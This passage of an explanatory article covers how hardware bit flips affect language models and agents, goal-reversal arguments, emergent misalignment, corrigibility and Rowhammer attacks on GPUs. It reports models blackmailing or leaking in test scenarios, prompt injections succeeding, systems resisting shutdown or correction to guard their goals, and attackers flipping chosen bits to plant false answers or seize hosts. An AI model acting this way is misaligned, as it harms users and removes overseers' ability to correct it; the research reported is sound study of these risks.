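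But a changed answer may still be correct. To find out how often changed answers are wrong, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, picked 30 numbers at random from the cached blocks of a system prompt. They flipped either the highest fraction bit or the sign bit of each, one at a time, and asked Qwen3-8B the same questions before and after. This gave 188,340 flip-item draws, each pairing one flip with one question the undamaged model had answered correctly. The table gives the results for the fraction bit.

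| Task | Correct answers that changed | Harmful share of changes | Correct answers made wrong, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 13% | 0.023 | 29 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 0.060 | 380 |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.59 | 31 |

Code and trivia have almost the same rate of harm, but for opposite reasons. A program can change in many ways and still pass its tests. A trivia answer is only a few words long, so it rarely changes, but when it does it usually becomes a different answer. The trivia figure is somewhat too high because the scoring marked "Tamar River" wrong when the expected answer was "Tamar". When Yamamoto and Matsuura judged the answers themselves, the harmful share was 0.47. Sign flips gave nearly the same results as fraction flips on every task.

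Many of the harmless changes are no more than normal operation produces anyway. GPUs process requests in batches, and a different mix of requests in the batch can change which of two nearly tied options the model picks, as a bit flip can. Changing the batch altered 11% of the programming answers but made none of them wrong, while a flip altered 13%. On the multiple-choice questions, changing the batch made 1.5% of answers wrong and a flip made 3.8% wrong, so the flip did damage beyond ordinary variation.

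Almost all the harm occurred on questions where the model was already unreliable. Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each question from the undamaged model and called a question fragile if any of them was wrong. Fragile questions made up 11% of the trivia set but accounted for all the harm on it. On multiple-choice reasoning, they accounted for 627 of 659 harmful results. The same flip would therefore do much less harm in a service whose users mostly ask easy questions than in one whose users ask hard ones.

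In the last task, the system prompt described a support assistant for a software company and told it to politely decline requests for medical advice. After 11 of the 30 fraction flips, the model declined at least one request as instructed but then made a medical claim. The same happened after 8 of the 30 sign flips. In one answer, the model linked a stiff neck to the user's pillow or sleeping position, and in another it said that redness could indicate an infection that needed treatment.

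The effect was narrow, although it looks like an assistant drifting from its instructions. All the failures came from two of the 89 requests in the test, and an automated check suggests that the undamaged model also sometimes fails on those two. The flip seems to have changed decisions that were already close. Nothing in the results suggests that the model had become more likely to give medical advice in general.

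An operator would struggle to spot any of this from the answers. The harmful answers were coherent, and they all kept the required format on every task except multiple-choice reasoning. They also occurred on questions where users might expect an occasional mistake. Yamamoto and Matsuura conclude that operators should check the cached blocks themselves, which a later section describes. The harm that accumulates before a check depends on how long the corrupted block stays in the cache. They cite traffic records from a large cloud provider in which 99% of cached blocks were last used within 97 seconds, but blocks for system prompts remained in use for up to 20 hours.

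The experiment covered one model and one system prompt, and working ECC would have repaired any of its single flips in memory.

### Agents that run on a damaged model

An agent can turn a wrong token into a wrong action, but it also sees the result of that action and can try again. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested which of these effects matters more. They ran agents 6,814 times on 218 tasks, with more than 2,400 clean runs and more than 4,300 faulted ones. In each faulted run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left them flipped for the whole run. They flipped two because error-correcting code (ECC) memory can repair one flipped bit but not two.

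The tasks came from three benchmarks. HomeBench tests whether a model can turn requests into commands for smart-home devices. AgentDojo gives an agent tools and a job, and also tests it with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text the agent reads. Agentic Misalignment puts a model in a fictional company where it could do something harmful. Rubey and colleagues don't give the number of tasks from each benchmark, but their percentages fit 18 from Agentic Misalignment and 100 from AgentDojo, which would leave 100 from HomeBench.

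On HomeBench, Qwen3.6-27B handled 75.6% of requests exactly right in clean runs and 71.4% in faulted runs. The drop is probably real, because chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time if there were 800 clean and 1,500 faulted runs, which is what 100 tasks would give with the fewest runs per task in the study's range.

The most noticeable failure was the token storm, in which a model repeats a single token until it reaches its length limit. On AgentDojo this happened in 11.3% of faulted runs with Qwen3.6, 4.8% with Granite4.1-30B and 1.3% with Qwen3.8-27B. No agent recovered, because a storm contains no valid action and the benchmark ends the run. Flipping two random bits out of 16 hits the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time, so the rate for Qwen3.6 is about what one would expect if its weights were in BF16 and nearly every such flip caused a storm. The other two models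 evidently kept working after many of these flips, or failed in some other way.

Token storms also make a model more expensive to run, because they add output tokens. Faults increased the average output on HomeBench from 1,656 tokens to 2,505, and by 38% across all three benchmarks. Runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the extra tokens, and a typical faulted run was only slightly longer than a clean one.

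Agents did better with malformed tool calls, such as a command with a missing or misnamed field. In faulted runs that contained one, Qwen3.6 still completed the user's task 24.4% of the time, Qwen3.8 25.9% and Granite 3.3%. Sometimes the agent noticed that the change it wanted had not happened and issued a corrected call. Other times it found the mismatch by comparing its call with the tool's specification. A test that stopped at the first faulty output would have counted all these successful runs as failures.

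The faults may not have caused all of the malformed calls. Qwen3.8 had by far the highest rate of them, at 61.4%, but it completed more tasks with faults (57.0%) than without (51.0%), which would be surprising if the flips had caused most of the errors. The other two models completed slightly fewer tasks with faults, with Qwen3.6 falling from 56.0% to 52.3% and Granite from 32.0% to 28.4%.

A few faults produced actions that were well formed but wrong. In examples from Qwen3.6, the agent misread a number, changed a transaction for no reason, and sent an urgent report to the wrong recipient. The airline's assistant could fail in the same way by entering the wrong refund amount in a valid booking update, which the software that carries out the command would not reject. Rubey and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't say how common they are. The errors look like mistakes by a slightly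 less competent agent, and none suggests that the agent was pursuing a different goal.

### Do random faults make agents more harmful?

Safety behaviour might be easier to damage than general ability. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) suggests that even undirected changes, including hardware faults and random noise in the weights, may be enough to weaken it. The third benchmark in the study by Rubey and colleagues, Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, measures this kind of behaviour. It is based on Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of artificial scenarios designed to push models into acting against the company they work for. The benchmark tests whether a model will blackmail someone, leak confidential information, or stop the rescue of a person from a fire in a data centre. A second model reads each response and gives it two scores, one for harmful action and one called the classifier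 verdict.

| Model | Harmful action, clean runs | Harmful action, faulted runs | Classifier verdict, clean runs | Classifier verdict, faulted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% | 38.9% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

The rise for Qwen3.6, the most alarming result in the study, could easily be due to chance. The percentages fit 18 clean runs and about 90 faulted runs per model, which would mean Qwen3.6 acted harmfully in 6 of 18 clean runs and 38 of 90 faulted ones. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 60% of the time. The true effect of the faults could plausibly be anything from a 15 percentage point fall in the rate of harmful behaviour to a 33 point rise. At the same rates, the study would have needed roughly seven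 times as many runs for the gap to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

The small falls in the other two models are no better supported. Each model's clean rate for harmful action represents one run out of 18, so one more or one fewer harmful run would change it by more than five percentage points. *From 8B to Frontier*, which tested undamaged models in the same scenarios, used 100 runs per condition. It also notes that the two scores sometimes disagree, and Thomson, in *Prism*, reports a flaw in the benchmark's built-in scorers. Rubey and colleagues themselves call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

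In the prompt-injection tests, faults had almost no average effect on how often attacks succeeded. The comparison included only clean and faulted runs in which the agent had encountered the injected instructions and still done the user's task properly, so that a broken model would not be counted as safe. Attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6 in 32.7% of clean runs and 32.5% of faulted ones. The rate rose from 2.6% to 3.0% for Qwen3.8 and fell from 51.3% to 49.7% for Granite.

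An average over many random faults could still hide a few dangerous ones. Rubey and colleagues therefore chose one fault that had already caused a prompt injection to succeed against Qwen3.6. They reproduced the fault and ran the damaged model on all the AgentDojo samples. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31% for the clean model, while the agent completed 58% of its tasks, compared with 56%. In a group of tasks set in the messaging service Slack, attack success rose from 57% to 92%.

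Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a random error that leaves a model capable but makes it serve someone else, though the evidence is suggestive at best. If each overall rate comes from 100 cases, the probability of a 12-point gap by chance alone is about 0.11. Comparing the two models case by case might be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't give those results. The selection also favours a high figure, because the replay covered the whole benchmark, including the kind of case on which the fault had already caused a failure. The Slack result is more striking, but it covers one group of tasks, reported because the effect was largest there, and the paper doesn't give the number of cases in that group.

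Even if the effect is real, one hand-picked fault can't show how common such faults are. The flat average implies that they are either rare or balanced by others that make the agent harder to fool. Replaying a few dozen faults chosen without regard to their results, each across the whole benchmark, would help show which is true.

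## Could a small error reverse a system's goal?

The random faults in these experiments made models slightly less competent or broke them, but none is known to have given a model the opposite of its intended goal. AI safety theorists have worried about that possibility because a system might store its goal as a formula, V, that scores every possible outcome, and use a planner to search for the actions with the highest score. An error that puts a minus sign in front of V would leave the planner intact, so it would search as well as before, but for the actions with the lowest original scores.

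An airline assistant built this way might score a prompt refund at +10, doing nothing at 0, and cancelling the traveller's booking without a refund at −10. If the signs of these scores flipped, the assistant would choose the cancellation and carry it out competently. An assistant with an unrelated goal, such as sending as few messages as possible, would probably leave the booking alone, so the traveller would be better off with that assistant than with the inverted one.

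### Designs that sit close to a disaster

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a far more powerful kind of AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of a "fate worse than death", meaning any outcome worse than an AGI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AGI that maximises an exact formula for human values is very close in design to one that minimises it. If the design is otherwise poor, a cosmic ray that flips one sign could turn the first into the second. The reversed system would have a precise description of what people most want to avoid, whereas a paperclip maximiser has no particular reason to make anyone suffer.

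Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, calls such cases near misses, because alignment almost succeeds and the result is worse than if nobody had tried. One of his examples is a human error from 2016, when an aide asked the IT staff of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign whether a security warning sent to its chairman, John Podesta, was real. A staff member called it "a legitimate email" and advised an immediate change of password, but later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". A gibberish reply would have done no harm, but this one gave hackers access to the account.

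Tomasik also offers a rough calculation, which assumes that the future will contain a millionth of the suffering an AGI could create. An AGI that opposes suffering could remove that millionth at best, while a reversed one could create all the rest. If the chance of reversal were above one in a million, giving an AGI this goal would do more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and the sign-flip scenario "hopefully unrealistic", and doubts that near misses are clearly worse overall than other failures. Such small probabilities attract interest because so much suffering is at stake. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) treats severe suffering on that scale as a risk to consider alongside extinction.

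Some remedies are ordinary engineering. Tomasik suggests error-correcting memory against cosmic rays, and separate teams that each write out the goal so that a human sign error shows up as a mismatch. Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the goal:

$$U = V + W$$

Here W gives the worst possible score to something harmless, such as a sheet of paper with a particular long number written on it. If the sign of U flips, the AGI fills the universe with those sheets, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Yudkowsky rejects this patch because an AGI that can redesign itself would see that W is the only reason anyone would ever produce the sheets, so the best way to prevent them would be to delete W from its successor. A decoy event that occasionally happens anyway might avoid this problem, but its weight would have to be low enough that the AGI didn't neglect everything else to prevent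 it.

The deeper remedy is to give the system no description of which side effects would be worst. An early AGI could do limited tasks without one, avoiding all side effects except those its operators had approved. People who label examples for it could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". A flipped sign might still be catastrophic, but it would no longer direct the system towards outcomes worse than death. Yudkowsky doesn't think designers can keep a system as far from ordinary catastrophes, since any system powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it. Similarly, he says, a calculator that answers 34 to 17 + 17 is close in design to one that answers −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error.

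Readers of the page raised two objections. First, a system that rates all terrible outcomes equally would have no reason to prefer extinction to something worse if those were the only options. Second, it's hard to see how anyone could teach a system what people value without teaching it what they don't, because finding out whether someone values freedom from pain means comparing it with pain. The second objection seems especially hard to answer for language models, which already have the information this remedy would withhold because they learn from huge quantities of human writing, including a great deal about suffering. For these models, the important question is whether an error could make them pursue what people want to avoid.

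### The sign error at OpenAI

In one well-documented case, a reversed sign produced a competent model with the wrong aim. It happened at OpenAI during the research described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights to continue passages from books in a positive, happy style. Human labellers chose the best of four continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each continuation a score, r. The researchers then trained the language model to write continuations that scored highly.

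Training on the score alone ruins a model's English. In a run without any constraint, the model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!" because they pleased the scorer. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model:

$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Here, π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

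A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. Reversing all of R would reward the model for unhappy text and also for straying from natural language, which would usually produce gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues describe the bug in one paragraph, and the arithmetic that fits their account is that the two reversals cancelled out in the penalty term:

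$$R_{\text{bug}} = -r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

The model was now trying to get the lowest score while still writing like the original. The paper's formula for the ideal model under a penalty of this kind makes the effect clearer. Such a model gives each continuation a probability proportional to

$$\rho \times e^{\,r/\beta}$$

and the bug changes the exponent to −r/β. Suppose β is 0.5 and the original model considers two continuations equally likely, a happy one with a score of 1 and an unhappy one with a score of −1. Correct training would make the happy one about 55 times as likely as the other. The bug makes the unhappy one 55 times as likely. A string of nonsense that the original model considered a billion times less likely remains very rare either way, because the formula still multiplies by ρ.

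The instructions told labellers to give very low scores to sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text, even if its attitude was positive. The model soon produced only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. Ziegler and colleagues, who call this "maximally bad output", were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a training run, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

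This was a code error during training, not corruption of a deployed model. The wrong sign affected every update of the run that produced the finished weights. The training program uses r, β and R, but a deployed language model doesn't normally contain them, so a bit flip in its weights could not change the sign that caused the trouble at OpenAI.

Some deployed systems do keep a sign that an error could reverse. A service might generate several answers and return the one a reward model scores highest. If an error reversed that comparison, users would get the lowest-scoring answer each time, and it would still be fluent because a working model had written it. A system that keeps learning after deployment also keeps its reward formula. The sign-reversal argument applies much better to these systems than to a fixed set of weights.

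### The odds of a random reversal

A model with 27 billion weights at 16 bits each has 4.32 × 10¹¹ bits. Nobody knows how many of them, if any, would reverse a given goal if flipped. Assume, purely for illustration, that 1,000 would. The probability that one random flip hits any of them is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{4.32 \times 10^{11}} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about one in 432 million. An earlier estimate gave a service with 10,000 GPUs about 45 silent hardware incidents a year. If every one of them flipped a random bit in the weights, which is a pessimistic assumption, the service would suffer a reversal about once in 10 million years.

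The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that 1,000 bits could each reverse the goal if flipped, and experiments are far from able to check that number. The agent tests by Rubey and colleagues included about 4,300 faulted runs with two flips each. If none of those runs contained a reversal, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate below about one in 2,900 flips. That would still allow up to 150 million such bits in a model of this size, and with that many, the service would have a reversal about every 64 years. The argument for a much smaller number has to be based on how networks work, and the best evidence about that concerns deliberate retraining.

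### What retraining can do

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law and other subjects. One model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, although it gave the model only a single score for each answer. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

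They then looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction in that activity. They tested 1,000 features whose activity had increased after the bad training, adding each one's direction to the original model's activity. Ten strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the most effective one, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. They kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on four open-weight models, in which steering a single feature produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases.

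These results make the sign-reversal argument more plausible for a trained network than it first looks. A model's behaviour depends partly on a few directions, and reversing the push along one of them can change that behaviour broadly while leaving the model's English intact. But a direction is a pattern across thousands of numbers, so it isn't stored in any single bit.

If a model represents each token with 5,120 numbers, a flipped weight in a layer's final step directly changes only one of them. To push the model one unit along a direction spread evenly across all 5,120, that one number would have to change by about 72 units (roughly the square root of 5,120). Nearly all of that change would be unrelated to the direction, so the model would be more likely to produce gibberish than to adopt a new persona. Some directions may depend on far fewer numbers, and a flipped weight could have a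 larger effect along those.

Training avoids this problem by calculating which way to adjust each weight to move the model towards the example answers. If 27 billion equally influential weights each move slightly in the useful direction, their effects add up. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical combined effect about 164,000 times smaller. The example answers are also fluent, so training corrects changes that damage the model's language, while random errors have no such correction.

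Retraining can change a model's behaviour by adjusting relatively few numbers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier teams produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, an add-on that changes a whole grid of weights according to one simple pattern. For a 5,120 by 5,120 grid, the adapter uses 10,240 numbers to change about 26 million weights in a coordinated way.

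The content of the training seems to matter more than the disturbance to the model's weights. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets known to produce emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These showed almost no misalignment, although they went through the same training procedure. This is indirect evidence about hardware faults, but it suggests that changing many weights doesn't make a model malicious unless the changes specifically favour malicious behaviour.

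Emergent misalignment also isn't a clean reversal of a model's values. Domingues and colleagues tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect fades as prompts become less like the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, including two models with 27 billion weights, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the malice of the answer was −0.73. A model whose goal had simply been inverted shouldn't show this pattern.

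Li and colleagues also dispute that all models share one misalignment direction. In one model, the directions produced by training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, but the medical direction had almost nothing in common with the one from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that the toxic persona was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined.

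Researchers also disagree about how stable the altered state is. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports equally quick recoveries at first, but attributes them largely to differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

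### Would a capable system guard its own goal?

A sufficiently capable system might prevent a reversal by itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced goal-directed systems would protect their utility functions, the formulas that score outcomes for them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. That future is terrible by the agent's present standards, so it has a reason to prevent the change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) lists measures such a system would take, including storing data redundantly with error detection, keeping it in several places and defending itself against intruders.

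Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to write out their goals explicitly so that later versions would keep serving them. Such a system would have the compact formula that the sign-reversal argument requires, and a strong reason to protect it. Today's language models have no such formula, and the fault experiments give no evidence that a model detects or repairs damage to its own weights.

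A system that guards its goal would also resist people who had every right to change it. Omohundro's example is a chess robot that refuses an update to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues explain in *Corrigibility* (2015) that a system that maximises U would still judge a correction by U, and find it bad, even after learning that its programmers meant it to maximise something else. By the same reasoning, if an error got past the system's defences and reversed its goal, the system would protect the reversed goal and treat an operator who tried to restore a clean copy as an intruder.

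Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, doesn't deceive its programmers, and repairs or reports broken safety measures. They studied a simple case, a button that tells the system to shut down, and showed that a badly chosen reward for obeying it gives the system a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal operation earns 10 points and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The system can give up one point to reduce that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9.

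| Reward for shutting down when told | Leave the button alone | Pay to prevent the press | Pay to cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for being shut down is low, the system does best by preventing the button press, and if it is high, by causing it. The system leaves the button alone only when shutting down and continuing to run are worth about the same. Even then, Soares and colleagues knew of no formula that met all their requirements, including that any new system the first one builds must also obey the button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress since then on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible, and proposes a way to convert existing goals.

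Some philosophers doubt that all AI systems would guard their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it but deny that rationality requires the agent to keep it. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the step from "self-preservation would help with most goals" to "most agents will pursue it". Real systems may have many goals, and whether they resist shutdown depends on how they weigh them. If these critics are right, AI systems might be easier to correct but less reliable at protecting their goals from corruption.

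## What can an attacker do by flipping bits in memory?

The odds of a random bit flip are a poor guide to what happens when an attacker chooses the bit. With a technique called Rowhammer, a program can flip bits in memory it has no permission to change by reading its own memory very fast. Researchers have used it to cripple models, plant false answers and take over computers, though so far only on certain kinds of hardware.

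### How reading one row alters the next

Computer memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. To read a cell, the memory has to open its whole row, which drains a little charge from the adjacent rows. The next refresh normally restores this charge. But if a program opens one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell in an adjacent row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

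Flipping bits has become easier as manufacturers pack memory cells closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that a flip took about 139,000 openings in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in its successor DDR4 and 4,800 in one type of phone memory. On the GPU studied in the paper, the memory refreshes every 22 milliseconds and needs about 45 nanoseconds between openings, which allows nearly 500,000 openings between refreshes.

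Permission checks don't stop this attack, because they only control which addresses a program may read or write. A program that hammers a row reads only its own addresses, so it breaks no rule, but it can still flip bits in a neighbouring row that holds another user's data, such as a model's weights.

### From ordinary computers to GPUs

Researchers demonstrated Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory in 2014, and within a year others had used it to take control of an operating system. Chip makers then added a defence that detects rows a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers bypassed it in DDR4 and later in DDR5. Attacks on GPUs took longer to develop, partly because GPU memory responds more slowly, which limits how fast a simple program can hammer it.

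GPUHammer was the first successful attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar hammered four memory banks in an Nvidia A6000 workstation card, with error correction (ECC) switched off, and got eight bit flips. Some of the flips could land on the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, and a single flip there cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by between 56% and 80%.

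Nvidia responded in July 2025 by advising customers to switch ECC on. Its notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), cited the researchers' finding that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". That was correct for GPUHammer, which caused isolated flips that ECC could repair. But on these cards ECC can slow programs by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory, so some owners leave it off. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC disabled by default.

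Their own attack went much further than lowering a model's accuracy. They used bit flips to corrupt the tables that control which parts of the GPU's memory each program can use, which let their program read and write all of it. They copied a language model's weights and stole cryptographic keys. They also altered one branch in the code of a shared mathematics library, which reduced the accuracy of models from as high as 80% to 0%. This left the weights intact, so checking the weights alone would not have detected the change. Finally, they gained full control of the host computer.

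For altering a system's goals, the memory access gained through bit flips matters more than the flips themselves. An attacker with that access no longer depends on which memory cells happen to be weak, and could replace any or all of the weights with values of their choosing.

### GPUThor and the limits of ECC

In August 2026, some of the same researchers published *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an attack that produces far more flips. They tested four workstation cards with ECC off and got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. ECC would have repaired more than 99% of the roughly 190,000 flips across the four cards. The exceptions were flips that fell within the same 16 bytes, the amount of data that one ECC check covers. This happened with two flips in 387 places and with three flips in two places. Because the attack causes so many flips,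 the few that ECC can't repair are enough for an attack.

The team then switched ECC on, but only on their own A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the provider didn't offer the option. Hammering four banks for about a day each produced 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, or about one an hour. On the Summit supercomputer, such errors occurred by accident about once per GPU every 220 years. The cards differ, so the comparison is rough, but the rate under attack was nearly two million times higher.

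Each of these errors stops every program on the card until somebody resets it. A cloud provider needs about 18 minutes for a reset, so one error per hour of running time would put the card out of use for about five and a half hours a day.

The same test also produced a more worrying, silent error. Three bits flipped together, and ECC wrongly changed a fourth and reported a successful repair. Lin and colleagues infer that the card uses one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. By the earlier count of check bits, that is one bit too few to detect every double flip, so two flips might sometimes get through as well.

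With that one silent error, they took full control of the host computer while ECC was running. They could also exploit errors that ECC had detected, because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds before it shut down. ECC did make the attack much slower. A takeover of the A6000 took about a minute from start to finish with ECC off, whereas the preparation alone took four days with it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes a takeover with ECC on for all four cards, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000.

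Nvidia issued a new notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, summarised it for the people who run its machines. Nvidia still recommends ECC, but now together with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's main memory a GPU can reach. It also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. OSG warns against treating ECC as a complete defence and adds that a driver update can't fully fix the problem.

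The IOMMU is only a partial defence. Lin and colleagues needed it off when they used detected errors, but not when they used the silent error. It also protects the host's memory, not the GPU memory that holds a model's weights. Error counts are an imperfect warning too, because the count of corrected errors on these cards becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

### Which systems are exposed?

An attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. This can happen when a cloud provider lets several customers take turns on one GPU, or when the owner of a private machine runs software from an untrusted source. The airline's customers can only send text to its assistant, which doesn't give them this kind of access.

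The card must also have vulnerable memory. All four cards on which GPUThor worked (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) use a type called GDDR6 and belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. Lin and colleagues found no flips on several other cards, including the newer L4 and L40 and the RTX 4090, which uses a related type, GDDR6X. They also found none on the A10, although it is an Ampere card with GDDR6, so the type of memory alone doesn't determine whether the attack works. The chips' built-in defences may differ.

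The largest models mostly run on data-centre accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked chips. Nobody has yet demonstrated Rowhammer on one of these accelerators. GPUHammer produced no flips on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on an A30. Some press coverage suggested that the GPUThor takeover could work on the A100, but GPUThor says only that the A100's ECC would also miss a triple flip if an attacker could cause one.

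HBM isn't immune to Rowhammer in principle. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun and Osseiran, 2023) reports that Rowhammer flipped bits in tests of six HBM2 chips on laboratory boards. Those boards gave the researchers much closer control over the memory than a program on a rented GPU has. Newer HBM adds error correction inside the chip, but Lin and colleagues expect it to fail against multiple flips, as similar protection did in DDR5. For now, the demonstrated risk is much greater for a small company that runs its model on a shared workstation card than for a large service with its own data-centre accelerators.

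### Why chosen flips do more than random ones

Random flips mostly land on weights that barely affect an answer, but an attacker can avoid those. A gradient measures how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the model's score for a particular output:

$$\text{change in score} \approx \text{gradient} \times \text{change in weight}$$

Suppose an attacker can change either of two weights by 0.5, and the score's gradient is 0.001 for the first weight and 10 for the second. Multiplying the change by the gradient gives an estimated shift in the score of 0.0005 for the first weight and 5 for the second. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate gradients to find the few weights that matter most for a particular purpose. These estimates are less reliable for large changes, and a flipped bit can change a weight by a large amount, so attackers also have to test the candidates.

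A large model has so many bits that a random flip is unlikely to hit one that could reverse the model's goal, if any such bits exist. Its size would not protect it from an attacker who could search for and identify such a bit, then flip it deliberately.

*SBFA*, a 2025 paper on attacks of this kind, reports that one well-chosen flip can wreck a language model, whereas an earlier attack needed three to ten. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, compared *SBFA* with other attacks and found that a single flip cut Llama-3.1-8B's scores to zero on tests of reading, mathematics and trivia. This happened even when the model's weights were 8-bit integers, the format that had been least affected by random flips, so resilience to accidental flips is poor evidence that a model will withstand an attack.

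The method of choosing bits makes a large difference. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested single flips in language models, chosen by several search methods, and found that the damage varied between methods. Some flips made a model tend to give the same output whatever the input. The study also flipped the same bits in models that handle both images and text and were built on those language models. This matters because an attacker could study a public model and then attack a private product that contains it.

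*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that flipping a single chosen bit made a model answer ordinary questions with "humans should be exterminated", which the paper calls "Artificial Bad Intelligence". But models with flips in this category averaged only 5.2% accuracy, compared with 57.3% for models with randomly chosen flips and 73.5% for an undamaged model. A model that gets almost everything wrong has lost the ability to pursue a goal, even if its sentences sound hostile. The contrast between chosen and random flips is credible, but the exact figures deserve caution because the random flips did more harm than other studies would suggest.

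### Changing one answer and leaving the rest

A wrecked model is easy to notice. Guo and colleagues tried to make models answer two questions falsely but otherwise behave normally. The questions were who the first president of the United States was and which mountain is the highest in the world. Their search used gradients to find bit flips that favoured the false answers, while also accounting for damage to the answers to unrelated questions. It succeeded on all three models they tried, with between 3 and 14 flips.

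A handful of flips can do this because the attacker only has to make one token outscore another at one point in the text, which is a much smaller change than altering the model's general character. When Llama was about to name the first president, it gave "George" a score of 26.4 and "John" 17.4. With ordinary sampling, that gap makes "George" about 8,100 times as likely, but "John" was already among the leading alternatives. Forcing an answer that is far down the model's ranking takes more flips and does more damage to its other outputs, as the results for Qwen3-8B show.

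| False answer | Flips needed | Score on maths problems | Score on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Henry Harrison (a later president) | 1 | 84% | 49% |
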